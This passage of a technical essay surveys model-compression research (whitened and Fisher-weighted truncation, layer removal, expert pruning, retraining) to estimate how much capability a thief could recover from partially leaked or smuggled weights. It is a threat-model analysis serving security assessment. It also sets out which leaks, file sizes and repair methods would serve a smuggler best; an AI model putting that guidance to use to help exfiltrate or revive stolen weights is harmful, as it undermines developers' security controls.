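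The Fisher-weighted method accounts for how each output error affects the model's final loss, which whitening does not. It starts from the Fisher matrix, an average of products of gradients that estimates how changes to any two weights jointly affect the loss. For a LLaMA-2-7B matrix with 45 million weights, the Fisher matrix would have about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries, so Chekalina and colleagues approximate it by combining two much smaller matrices, A for the input side and B for the output side. If A = L_A L_Aᵀ and B = L_B L_Bᵀ, the estimated rise in loss from replacing W with W′ is proportional to ‖L_Bᵀ(W − W′)L_A‖². As with whitening, the best W′ comes from truncating the rescaled matrix, here L_BᵀWL_A, and then undoing the scaling, but now on both sides.

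They calibrated on general web text instead of text from the test corpus, so their perplexities are less likely to understate the damage from truncation. The accuracy columns below show the share of the intact model's above-chance accuracy that the copy kept, combined over six multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. Guessing would score about a third on these tests.

| Share removed | LLaMA-2-7B chat: perplexity | LLaMA-2-7B chat: accuracy kept | Llama-3.1-8B: perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy kept |
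|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.94 | 100% | 7.20 | 100% |
| 20% | 11.1 | 68% | 22.57 | 66% |
| 30% | 13.92 | 43% | 35 | 49% |
| 40% | 16.70 | 30% | 69 | 20% |
| 50% | 37.80 | about 0% | 176 | 8% |

So with half the parameters gone, almost nothing measurable is left on these fairly easy tests. (On one of them, OpenBookQA, the LLaMA-2 copy scores 15%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Leaving that test out raises the "about 0%" to about 5%.)

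Performance on exam questions drops sooner. MMLU is a collection of four-option exam questions from many academic subjects, and the intact LLaMA-2 chat model scored 46% on it. Removing 5% of the parameters lowered the score to 40%, a loss of more than a quarter of the model's above-chance accuracy, while perplexity rose only from 6.94 to 7.16. Removing 20% lowered the score to 32%, which left a third of the above-chance accuracy on MMLU, compared with two thirds on the easier tests.

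Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rises much more than LLaMA-2-7B's at the same cut. Chekalina and colleagues attribute this to its training on 15 trillion tokens, which in their view leaves little redundancy in the weights. If they are right, a truncated copy of a heavily trained commercial model would be less useful, although the two models differ much less in accuracy than in perplexity. Larger models seem to lose less. When Wang and colleagues removed 20% of LLaMA-7B with SVD-LLM V2, its average accuracy on six tests fell from 57% to 54%, while LLaMA-30B's fell only from 61% to 60%. A leading developer's model is both larger and more heavily trained than any of these, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger.

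SVD-LLM V2 outperforms SVD-LLM because it calculates the whitening more stably and gives different matrices different ranks. In LLaMA-3 8B, the same cut causes a much larger output error in layer 27's query matrix than in layer 1's, so the method removes less from layer 27. On LLaMA-7B with 20% removed, SVD-LLM has a perplexity of 7.94. Changing only the ranks lowers it to 7.91, changing only the whitening calculation lowers it to 7.43, and changing both lowers it to 7.12. The compression takes 18 minutes on one A100 GPU, so the computing required would not deter a smuggler.

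Wang and colleagues also tested arithmetic on GSM8K, where the model has to produce the answer itself and guessing rarely works. LLaMA-3 8B scored 45% intact and 40% after SVD-LLM V2 had removed 20% of its parameters, compared with 31% for the original SVD-LLM. This result rests on one model and one mild cut, because the other two models could hardly do the problems even when intact (LLaMA-7B scored 9% and OPT-6.7B scored 1%).

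Some of the accuracy figures in that paper look wrong. PIQA and WinoGrande offer two answers per question, so even a ruined model should get about half of them right. Wang and colleagues report 10% and 5% for a copy of LLaMA-7B compressed with an older method, and a model could only score that low by consistently picking the wrong answer. When Chekalina and colleagues applied the same method to LLaMA-2-7B, the scores on both tests stayed close to 50% or above. Perplexities are also hard to compare between papers. For SVD-LLM on OPT-6.7B with 20% removed, Safari and Hutter report 12.05 and Wang and colleagues report 16.04, so a difference of that size between two methods in different papers may not show that one method is better.

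### Low rank against low precision at the same file size

An outsider who can take only a limited number of bytes may do better with a coarsely quantized copy than with a low-rank one. Wang and colleagues compared the two on LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 when intact. At 2.8 GB, or about 3.3 bits per original parameter, a low-rank copy stored at 16 bits per number had a perplexity of 119, while a three-bit copy of the full matrices, made with the quantization method GPTQ, had 16.28. A copy with 30% of the parameters removed and the rest stored at four bits did best, at 9.97.

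At 1.5 GB, or about 1.8 bits per parameter, the low-rank copy had a perplexity of 99.64, while a copy that combined truncation with two-bit storage had 14.73. Oddly, the 1.5 GB low-rank copy appears to be better than the 2.8 GB one, perhaps because the settings differed. But the gap between the two 1.5 GB copies is far too wide for this to change the conclusion that filling the whole file with 16-bit singular vectors is a poor use of space if the aim is to run the copy as it is.

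### Cutting only the attention matrices

Results published in October 2026 were much more favorable to a thief. In *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept only a fifth of the attention storage in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and its perplexity rose from 7.61 to 9.22, or 1.21 times the original. SVD-LLM raised it to 66.29 with the same amount of attention storage.

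Their method exploits similarities between attention heads. An ordinary truncation factors the query, key and value matrices separately, although all three receive the same input and may use many of the same directions. Chen and colleagues instead stack the matrices of all the heads into a three-dimensional array and apply a Tucker decomposition, which writes each head's matrix as

Wⱼ ≈ U₁GⱼU₂ᵀ.

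All heads share U₁, which holds directions in the input space, and U₂, which holds directions inside a head. Each head has its own small matrix Gⱼ, which sets how strongly each input direction connects to each direction inside the head. The method also deletes many of these connections. It compresses the attention output matrix separately. It starts at the first layer and works upward, fitting each layer to the inputs it receives from the layers already compressed.

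This result does not apply to the whole model, because attention is only a small part of it. In LLaMA-3 8B, the attention matrices hold 16.7% of the parameters, so removing four fifths of them removes 13.4% of the model. The same cut removes 14.7% of Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues give no figure for Qwen3-32B, but if its proportions are similar, the copy with 1.21 times the perplexity still contains about 85% of the model, including every feed-forward matrix at full rank.

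Concentrating the cut on attention may be inefficient. Removing 13.4% of LLaMA-3 8B this way raised its perplexity from 6.14 to 10.44, whereas Wang and colleagues report 8.01 after removing 20% from all the matrices. The feed-forward matrices, which hold most of the weights, also have no heads that could share directions.

Even with the feed-forward matrices intact, arithmetic suffers badly. The table shows GSM8K accuracy, which Chen and colleagues measured on 200 problems.

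| Attention storage kept | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | 85.5% | 43.5% |
| Three fifths | 77.0% | 73.5% | 29.0% |
| Two fifths | 75.0% | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| One fifth | 28.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

With a fifth of its attention storage, Qwen3-32B loses about two thirds of its arithmetic score but keeps 84% of its above-chance accuracy on six general language tests. Its perplexity rises by 21%, which is a poor indication of the damage to arithmetic. That figure also understates the damage on other kinds of text, because Chen and colleagues used WikiText-2 for both calibration and testing. When they reduced LLaMA-3 8B from four fifths of its attention storage to one fifth, perplexity rose from 6.36 to 10.44 on WikiText-2, but from 10.09 to 29.18 on C4, a collection of web pages.

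These arithmetic scores are hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' 31% for LLaMA-3 8B after SVD-LLM had removed 20% of the whole model. When Chen and colleagues used SVD-LLM to remove 20% of the attention storage, about 3% of the model, the score was 4%. Sampling error can't explain the gap. Another method scored 33% at the same setting, so the problem may be specific to Chen and colleagues' SVD-LLM run. Still, the discrepancy is one more reason not to rely on the single GSM8K result for whole-model truncation.

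### Cutting a single matrix

An older finding seems to point the other way. In 2023, Sharma, Ash and Misra introduced layer-selective rank reduction, which truncates only one matrix. Cutting a well-chosen matrix to a tiny fraction of its rank could make a model more accurate on some tests, presumably because the discarded part had been interfering with the right answers.

This result does not show that the other matrices could lose as much rank. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with seven matrices each, 224 in total. Each feed-forward matrix holds about 0.7% of the parameters, so cutting one to almost nothing leaves more than 99% of the model intact. Every part of a layer adds its output to the vector passing through, so the model also keeps what the other parts contribute. And the method searches for a cut that helps, so its successes reflect the best candidate rather than a typical matrix.

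Truncating every matrix can easily destroy a model, even if each of the 224 removed parts is dispensable on its own, because the errors affect one another. A truncated layer passes on slightly wrong vectors, so the next layer, which is also damaged, has to work on inputs it wasn't trained for. When Chen and colleagues fitted each compressed layer without allowing for the changes in the layers below, LLaMA-3 8B's perplexity at a fifth of the attention storage was 33.65, compared with 10.44 when they allowed for them.

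### From the tested ranks down to adapter ranks

Adapters commonly have ranks between 8 and 64, far below any rank in the whole-model experiments. Safari and Hutter's most severe truncation keeps 20% of the parameters, which in a model of OPT-6.7B's shape means rank 410 in the attention matrices and 655 in the feed-forward matrices. Rank 64 in every matrix would keep 2.3%, and rank 8 would keep 0.3%.

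Wang and colleagues truncated LLaMA-7B somewhat further, to a 1.5 GB copy. The intact model takes up about 13.5 GB, so the copy is 11% of its size. That corresponds to a rank of about 230 in the square matrices, or about 155 if the file includes the embedding tables in full. The copy's perplexity was about 100, although this figure is hard to reconcile with the one for the larger copy. None of these four papers truncates a whole language model to a rank between 8 and 64.

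The closest experiment is by Chekalina and colleagues. They fine-tuned BERT separately for each of eight language-understanding tasks, then reduced its fully connected layers to various ranks, down to 1. The intact model's average score is 0.77, and guessing would give roughly 0.35.

| Rank of the fully connected layers | Share of the model removed | Plain truncation | Fisher-weighted truncation |
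|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 23% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 33% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 36% | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.37 | 0.51 |

At rank 50, plain truncation scores close to chance, while the Fisher-weighted copy keeps more than half of the above-chance score. Even at rank 1, the Fisher-weighted copy keeps over a third. But 60% of the model remains, including all the attention matrices, and sorting sentences into a few categories is much easier than writing text. On sentiment classification, the rank-1 copy scored 49%, which is no better than chance. The averages are also somewhat unreliable, because most rows of the detailed results list identical scores for two unrelated tasks, which looks like a copying error.

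The experiments suggest that an adapter-sized copy of every matrix would almost certainly produce nonsense if run as it stands, so any value it has would have to come from retraining. If the matrices are scaled the same way, a rank-64 copy can't have a smaller output error on the calibration text than a rank-410 copy, because it contains only some of the same terms. Perplexity need not follow output error exactly, but it was at least 280 at rank 410 even with the correction. A PiSSA adapter would probably do worse, because it uses a plain decomposition. Even with Hsu and colleagues' gradient weighting, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 354 with only 20% removed and 18,992 with half removed.

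## Removing whole layers

Someone who has only some of a model's layers can connect them directly and run the result. This works better than one might expect when only a few layers are missing, because each transformer layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it.

### Why a transformer can run with layers missing

Each layer adds its result to the vector it received. If xₖ is a token's vector on entering layer k, and fₖ stands for everything that layer computes, then

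xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + fₖ(xₖ).

Applying this repeatedly through a model with n layers gives

xₙ = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ₋₁(xₙ₋₁),

where x₀ comes from the embedding table. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A missing layer takes one term out of the sum, and the rest of the vector still arrives. If each layer replaced its input instead of adding to it, a missing layer would leave the next one with a completely unfamiliar kind of vector.

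The terms depend on one another, though. Without layer 10, layer 11 receives x₁₀ instead of x₁₁, which changes its contribution and that of every later layer. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, argue that removing a layer does little harm if the vector changes slowly from layer to layer, because x₁₀ is then close to x₁₁ and layer 11 gets nearly the same input as before. By the same argument, removing a whole block of layers does little harm if the vector leaving the block resembles the one that entered it.

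This also explains why early layers matter more. In a 32-layer model, removing the third layer changes the inputs of 29 later layers, while removing the thirtieth changes the inputs of only two. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports this difference in Falcon-H1, a model that combines attention with state-space components, another way of carrying information between tokens. Switching off the state-space components in the first third of the layers cut accuracy on MMLU exam questions from 56.8% to 25.5%, which is about chance, while switching them off in the last third cut it only to 53.8%.

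*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the usual pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, with distinct early layers and more redundant later ones, but an exception in LLaDA-8B, which learned to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next token. In LLaDA-8B, the vectors hardly change over the first 15 or more layers, and those layers tolerate heavier pruning than later ones. So the importance of early layers probably depends on how a model was trained as well as on the residual sum.

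### Removing the layers that change the vector least

Gromov and colleagues turned the argument into a rule for choosing layers. They take the vector x that enters a block and the vector y that leaves it, both for the last token of a text, and compute the angular distance

d = (1/π) × arccos(x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖)).

It is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposite. The procedure is then:

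1. Decide how many layers to remove, and compute the average d for every block of that length.
2. Delete the block with the smallest average and connect the layers on either side of it.
3. If necessary, "heal" the model with a short fine-tuning run, so that the layers after the gap can adjust to their new inputs.

The experiments covered seven open models from 2023, with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. Healing used 164 million tokens of web text for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 328 million for the larger ones. Storing the weights at four bits and training only adapters on the feed-forward matrices let each experiment fit on one A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory.

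The rule mostly picked blocks deep in the model, but not ones containing the last layer, which changes the vector a lot. MMLU accuracy after healing stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to chance.

| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU drops to chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | about 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | about 25% |
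| Qwen (7B and 14B) | about 20% |

Healing raised the MMLU scores only modestly and delayed the drop until slightly more layers had been removed. The point of collapse varies too much between models to predict it for a closed model from these results. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper models can spare more layers, or that small models have less redundancy because they trained on more data for their size.

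Without healing, the loss on next-token prediction rises sharply at about the point where MMLU accuracy collapses. With healing, it rises slowly and roughly in proportion to the number of layers removed, and in Llama-2-70B this continues smoothly until at least 80% of the layers are gone. A healed copy can therefore have a fairly low loss while scoring at chance on exam questions. The loss probably also understates the damage, since the healing text and the test text came from the same collection, C4.

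Other abilities suffer sooner. Llama-2-70B got worse at school mathematics (GSM8K) and at choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday description (HellaSwag) as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations. Deeper layers may do the multi-step computation that reasoning needs, or small errors may build up when a model writes many tokens before answering. To test these, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed flat as the first layers were removed, which they take as evidence for the first explanation. This evidence is fairly weak, because the intact model scored about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning and about 69% when it didn't. The written reasoning evidently wasn't helping, so errors in it may not have mattered much.

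### Choosing layers by their effect on accuracy

A layer that barely changes the vector's direction can still be essential. Suppose the vector has two coordinates, and the model's answer depends only on the second. One layer changes (100, 0) to (100, 1), an angular distance of 0.003, and a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000. Without the first layer, the second coordinate stays at 0 and the model loses the answer. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any labelled dataset, one can construct a transformer with perfect accuracy whose accuracy drops to zero when it loses the layer that changes the vector's direction least.

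Something similar happens in real models. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open 32-layer model, hardly changes the vector's direction, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% over ten datasets. The correlation between a layer's direction-based score and the change in accuracy from removing it was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo.

Hinostroza and colleagues measure a layer's relevance as the share of the model's above-chance test accuracy that is lost when they remove it. They remove the least relevant layer, measure all the others again, and repeat. Measuring again matters because layers compensate for one another. When they removed a quarter of Mistral's layers this way, using a set of mathematics problems as the test, accuracy on those problems was 44%, compared with 22% when they removed the layers that had scored lowest in the first round of measurements.

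Results on LLaMA-3-8B weaken the claim that reasoning needs every layer. Removing layers by the direction-based rule again lowered GSM8K and HellaSwag scores early. With the accuracy-based rule, GSM8K scores barely fell after two layers were removed, and HellaSwag scores held up for longer.

Before any healing, removing a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers with the accuracy-based rule reduced average accuracy on eight tests from 70.0% to 67.5%. The direction-based rule reduced it to 59.5%, which corresponds to about 71% of the intact model's above-chance accuracy. That is close to what Chekalina and colleagues' truncation kept in Llama-3.1-8B with 20% of the parameters removed (66%), although the tests differ. (A quarter of the layers is about 22% of the parameters in a model of this shape, because the embedding table and the output matrix remain.)

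The higher figure comes from choosing a different set of layers for each test. A copy with layers chosen for MMLU scored 63.0% on it, but one with layers chosen for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions scored only 35.1% on MMLU. When Hinostroza and colleagues chose the layers by accuracy at predicting words in web text, average accuracy on the eight tests fell to 50.2%, below the direction-based rule's average. The accuracy-based rule therefore suits someone who wants one skill from a model, but it can do worse than the direction-based rule at producing a general-purpose copy.

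They also healed the copies by fine-tuning them on each test's own training examples. The average scores below are scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. The random column averages five random choices of layers. Its 25% figure, 44.9, is converted to this scale from their detailed results.

| Layers removed | Accuracy-based rule | Direction-based rule | Random choice | MMLU accuracy, in the same order |
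|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 61.6%, 58.8%, 34.6% |
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 | 55.5%, 26.1%, 25.7% |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 25.8%, 24.3%, 25.2% |

With a quarter of the layers removed, healing eliminates nearly all the difference between the two rules. Random choice comes fairly close on PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense (78.7%, against 84.2% for the accuracy-based rule), but on MMLU it loses most of the intact model's above-chance accuracy. These results only partly support Hinostroza and colleagues' claim that random choice is also competitive at this level. With half the layers removed, only the accuracy-based rule keeps MMLU accuracy above chance.

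The healed scores are weaker evidence of what the remaining layers contained than they seem. Without this fine-tuning, the intact model scores about 54.7 on the same scale. Healed copies missing a quarter of their layers beat that score when either rule chose the layers, though not when the layers were chosen at random, so at least some of their score must come from the training examples. Hinostroza and colleagues also reported results from whichever of ten passes through the training data scored best on the test questions, which inflates the figures somewhat. The MMLU column may be more informative because fine-tuning added little there. The accuracy-based copy with half its layers missing scored 55.6% before healing and 55.5% after.

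### Which weights to retrain

Healing usually means training small adapters throughout the model. In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared this with retraining only the weights nearest the output. They removed the last 8 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned what remained on about 13 million tokens of instructions and answers. They measured average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score about 31%.

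| Weights retrained | Average accuracy | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, no retraining | 63.0% | 100% |
| Adapters in the remaining layers | 52.7% | 68% |
| Output matrix only | 56.0% | 78% |
| Output matrix and last three remaining layers | 58.1% | 84% |
| The same, with a different instruction set (15 million tokens) | 59.8% | 90% |

The result makes sense for a copy with its end missing, because the output matrix was trained on vectors that had passed through eight more layers. Retraining the last remaining layers addresses that mismatch directly. On the intact model, adapters and retraining the last layers performed equally well, so the advantage seems specific to repair. Retraining the last layers also took less time, about 2.2 hours on two A100 GPUs instead of 2.9.

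The comparison may be unfair to adapters, however. Lu and colleagues trained both methods with a learning rate of 0.00001, whereas Gromov and colleagues used up to 0.0003 for their adapters, so Lu and colleagues' adapters may have learned too slowly. The adapters also had only 16 million trainable weights, compared with 1.18 billion in the output matrix and last three layers. But more trainable weights don't always help. Gromov and colleagues found that smaller adapters generally gave better MMLU scores after healing, but a higher loss on web text in the one model where they checked. They suspect that larger adapters overfit to the web text.

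The choice of training text matters at least as much as the choice of weights. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned their copy on MMLU training questions, its average accuracy fell to 41.7%. Even on MMLU's own exam questions, it scored 58.9%, compared with 67.5% for the copy trained on general instructions. The latter was only 0.4 points below the intact model's 67.9%.

That copy also compares well with models that other developers trained from scratch. Its average of 59.8% is about equal to Qwen1.5-7B's and higher than the 56.0% of Baichuan2-7B, which was trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. An outsider with the first three quarters of a strong model might therefore get a useful general model with a few hours of GPU time. But none of the eight tests requires a written answer, and the GSM8K results suggest that losses would be larger on tests that do.

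### A leaked first half, last half or scattered set

In most of these experiments, the researchers had the whole model and chose which layers to remove. Someone smuggling layers out of an enclave could do the same. The direction-based rule took an average of about 9 minutes to pick a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers on one GPU, and the accuracy-based rule took 4.6 hours. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that picking half the layers of the 70-billion-parameter version would take 1.1 to 8.5 days on two H100 GPUs, depending on the test data. An outsider who gets whatever layers were on a breached server can't choose which ones to take or measure the relevance of the missing ones.

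Among partial leaks, researchers have come closest to testing a leaked first half. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler rule that removes the deepest layers but keeps the final one. Removing half the layers of Llama-2-70B this way leaves its first 39 layers and its 80th. Before healing, the pruned models did badly even when few layers were removed. After healing, they did about as well as models pruned by angular distance, so MMLU held up until somewhere near the halfway point. A leaked first half of Llama-2-70B, together with its final layer and output matrix, would be right around the point where performance collapses. Half of Mistral-7B, Phi-2 or Qwen would probably be well past it. Lu and colleagues' experiment more closely matches a leak that stops partway through the model, because they removed the final layer too. They describe the model as damaged once about 16 of its 32 layers were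 gone.

Someone who has only the first half of a model may also lack the output matrix. In some models, such as Gemma2-2B, the embedding table doubles as the output matrix, so they would already have it. In Llama-3.1-8B the output matrix is separate, and they would have to train its 525 million weights from scratch. Lu and colleagues started with the original output matrix, so their figures for the training needed to repair a model don't cover this case.

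An even smaller first part can be enough for very simple tasks. In *Why Lift so Heavy?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2024) kept only the first of GPT2-XL's 48 layers and fine-tuned it on 200 examples of each of four tasks, such as sorting news by topic or recognising emotions. It averaged 79.5%, compared with 77.0% for the full model. But a model can often do these tasks by spotting particular words. They also did not test a randomly initialised layer, so we don't know how much the layer's pretrained weights contributed to the result.

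A leaked last half is probably much less useful, at least if its holder runs it directly. Its first layer was trained on vectors that half the model had already processed, but would receive raw embeddings. In the closest test, Gromov and colleagues removed early layers from Llama-2-7B and got clearly worse MMLU scores than when they chose layers by angular distance. The Falcon-H1 result also suggests this, although it concerns one type of component in a third of the layers. None of these studies reports a test of exactly the last half of a language model. The holder could train new early layers to go in front of it, but would have no examples of the vectors those layers need to produce.

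Removing a scattered set of layers could work almost as well as removing a carefully chosen set, or it could leave the model useless. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers tested in LLaMA-2-7B raised perplexity by less than 0.5. If these increases added up, removing eight such layers would raise perplexity by less than 4 points. Removing the best set of eight found (layers 10 to 14, 24, 26 and 30) resulted in a perplexity of 14.2. Safari and Hutter give 5.47 for the intact model on WikiText-2, so if the test texts were similar, perplexity rose by about 8.7 points, more than twice that sum.

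Removing layers at random works far worse. Lu and colleagues removed a random quarter of the layers from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and then trained adapters. All three scored about as well as guessing. Gemma2-2B did much better, averaging 46.4% with random layers removed and 50.3% with its last layers removed. The outcome therefore depends heavily on luck or on the model. Hinostroza and colleagues recovered more performance after removing random layers, probably because they trained their models on the tests themselves.

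How much capability a random subset of layers retains depends partly on luck, because a few layers are indispensable. Hinostroza and colleagues identify layers 8 and 16 as critical in OLMo. A random half of its 32 layers has a (16 × 15)/(32 × 31), or about 24%, chance of including both, and a random three quarters has about a 56% chance. Someone who has both may still lack other layers that become important once their neighbours are missing.

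Which layers are removed seems to matter more than how many gaps they leave. The best set of layers to remove from LLaMA-2-7B leaves four separate gaps, and the accuracy-based rule, which can scatter its gaps, beats the direction-based one when 50% of layers are removed. Still, several small gaps may do more damage than one large gap. Gromov and colleagues expect this because every gap creates another mismatch for the next layer, and *Six Layers Less* (2026) found some support for it when it added a seventh layer to the best set of six to remove from Whisper, a speech recognition model.

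### Missing experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a leak could contain every layer but lack part of each one. Such a model replaces the feed-forward part of a layer with many parallel networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighting each by a number called its gate. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

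In a mixture-of-experts model, missing experts are easier to work around than missing layers. Someone with a partial copy can delete a missing expert's row from the router, which then selects the best of the remaining experts, and every token still passes through every layer.

REAP, a method from the chip company Cerebras, chooses which experts to delete. As *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) describes it, the method runs calibration text through the model and gives each expert j the score

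Sⱼ = average of gⱼ(x) × ‖Eⱼ(x)‖ over the tokens x that the router sends to it,

where gⱼ(x) is the gate and Eⱼ(x) is the expert's output. It then deletes the same share of experts from every layer, starting with the lowest scores, and leaves attention and any shared experts alone. An expert with an average gate of 0.1 and an output of length 20 scores about 2, so it outranks one with a gate of 0.6 and an output of length 2, which scores 1.2. Because the average covers only the tokens that an expert receives, a specialist that the router rarely uses can still score highly.

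The main alternative to deleting experts is to merge similar ones. *REAP the Experts* (2025) argues that merging causes errors no later adjustment can undo, because the router can no longer control the merged experts separately. Deleting experts leaves the remaining ones unchanged. The paper reports that its deletion method, REAP, keeps high accuracy across several model designs on tasks where the model has to write its answer. This result favors a thief, because models with missing layers tend to do badly on those tasks.

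But REAP removes the least useful experts, and it needs the intact model to find them. A leak that omitted experts at random would also lose important ones, so REAP's results are closer to a best case for the thief. The results also apply only if the thief has the attention matrices, the router and any shared experts. Without those parts, the remaining experts would be much harder to use, since nothing would compute their input vectors or choose which expert processes each token.

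## Repairing a damaged copy with up to a billion training tokens

A truncated model that produces nonsense may need little training to become usable again. Some methods need the full model during training, so only someone inside the enclave could use them. Others need only the copy and some ordinary text, so an outsider could use them too.

### Learning which directions to drop

The best results for low-rank copies come from Learnable Subspace Projections, a method that needs the full model (Bini, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression*). Whitened truncation finds the best cut for each matrix separately, whereas this method learns all the cuts together, based on their effect on the whole model's output.

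1. For a weight matrix W, choose k directions in the input space to remove. Make them perpendicular and of length one, and let them form the columns of a matrix U. The layer then computes W(x − UUᵀx), which means that it first subtracts from the input x its components along those directions. Matrices that receive the same input, such as query, key and value, can share one U. (For some matrices the method removes output directions instead, which works in the same way.)
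2. Start with roughly the directions that whitened truncation would drop. To set k, cut each matrix or group on its own by various amounts and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Then remove directions wherever this costs least per parameter saved.
3. Run text through the model twice, with the removals switched on and switched off. Adjust all the U's together so that the two sets of next-token probabilities come closer. W itself never changes.
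4. At the end, let the columns of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span what remains. Since I − UUᵀ = QQᵀ, the layer's matrix has become WQQᵀ, which splits exactly into two thin matrices, WQ and Qᵀ.

Bini and colleagues removed 70% of the parameters in Llama-2-7B's linear layers, or about 67% of the whole model. Training reduced the copy's perplexity on WikiText-2 from 222.8 to 10.9, compared with 5.5 for the intact model. After training, its average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests was 42.2%, compared with 56.9% for the intact model. Guessing would give about 32.5%, so the copy kept about 40% of the above-chance accuracy. Each pass over the training text covered about 2 million tokens. For a copy with half the parameters removed, the whole procedure took about ten hours, with the training split across four GPUs.

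Learning hardly changes how much of each original singular direction the copy loses. In Llama-2-7B, the median change was about 1% of the amount removed, yet perplexity fell twentyfold. After learning, the copy generally loses slightly more along directions with large singular values and slightly less along those with small ones, which fits Staats and colleagues' finding that small singular values can matter. Training all the cuts together probably also helps because their errors compound. In Llama-2-7B, the combined cuts moved the output probabilities 2.1 to 4.3 times as far as the sum of the shifts measured for each cut separately.

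The perplexity of 10.9 makes the copy look better than it is, because the training text came from the same collection as the test text. When Bini and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers, and divided the ranks more simply, perplexity on WikiText-2 with 70% of the parameters removed was 37.9. In a variant trained to predict WikiText-2 directly, a copy of OPT-1.3B with 30% removed reached 12.9, better than the intact model's 14.7. Removing parameters can't explain that improvement, so the copy must have adapted to the style of the test. The accuracy figures for Llama-2-7B are more informative because they come from copies trained on Alpaca.

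The third step uses all of W, so these results don't show that an outsider could repair a leaked copy. Training has to try removing different directions, and each choice keeps a different part of W. An outsider who has only WQ and Qᵀ can't try another choice because the rest of W is missing. The results give a lower bound on how much capability a file of this size could hold if someone prepared it with access to the full model. A smuggler with ten hours of computing inside an enclave could perhaps produce such a copy.

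### Mathematics suffers first

Even with this method, mathematical ability drops after a mild cut. Bini and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on MathQA, which has math word problems with five options each, and on five easier tests of common sense and school science. The training text was C4, the collection of web pages.

| Share of linear-layer parameters removed | MathQA accuracy | MathQA, above-chance accuracy kept | Other five tests, above-chance accuracy kept |
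|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 40.0% | 59% | 92% |
| 40% | 26.5% | 19% | 74% |
| 60% | 23.3% | 10% | 46% |

With 20% removed, the copy scores 78.3% on easy science questions, close to the intact model's 79.0%, but it has lost two fifths of its above-chance accuracy on MathQA. We can't use Llama-2-7B to check whether the pattern is general, because it scores only 28.1% on MathQA when intact.

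One possible reason is that web pages contain little mathematics, so training on them did little to preserve it. An experiment with an image model somewhat supports this. Bini and colleagues removed 70% of the model's linear-layer parameters and trained the cuts on either one image collection or a mixture of six, using the same number of images. When they tested the copy's features on three other collections, it scored 39.6% with the mixture and 33.0% with the single collection, compared with 47.4% for the intact model. The content of the training data therefore affects which abilities survive, and a smuggler who wanted mathematics could train on mathematics.

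How a copy divides its parameters among the matrices also matters. When Bini and colleagues removed 20% of Qwen3-4B, MathQA accuracy was 32.1% if they cut every matrix by the same proportion and 40.0% if they varied the proportion, though the two copies also handled the key and value matrices differently. But GSM8K scores also dropped early when Chen and colleagues truncated attention and when Gromov and colleagues removed layers, so I doubt that better data and better allocation would eliminate the problem.

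### Training only the truncated factors

SVD-LLM has an optional recovery stage that doesn't use the original weight matrix W, so an outsider with only the truncated copy could run it. Whitened truncation replaces W with the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The recovery stage trains small adapters on them, which had rank 8 in Bini and colleagues' tests, changing B to B + ΔB and A to A + ΔA. The product of the updated matrices still has rank at most r, the rank kept by truncation.

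Bini and colleagues ran this stage on the same text as their own method. In the table, the perplexities are for copies trained on WikiText-2, and the percentages are the share of above-chance accuracy kept by copies trained on Alpaca.

| Copy of Llama-2-7B | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened truncation, no training | 10.4 (55%) | 30.2 (18%) | 214.9 (about 0%) |
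| The same, after SVD-LLM's recovery stage | 6.5 (78%) | 8.4 (50%) | 13.3 (14%) |
| Learnable Subspace Projections | 6.6 (84%) | 8.0 (63%) | 10.9 (40%) |

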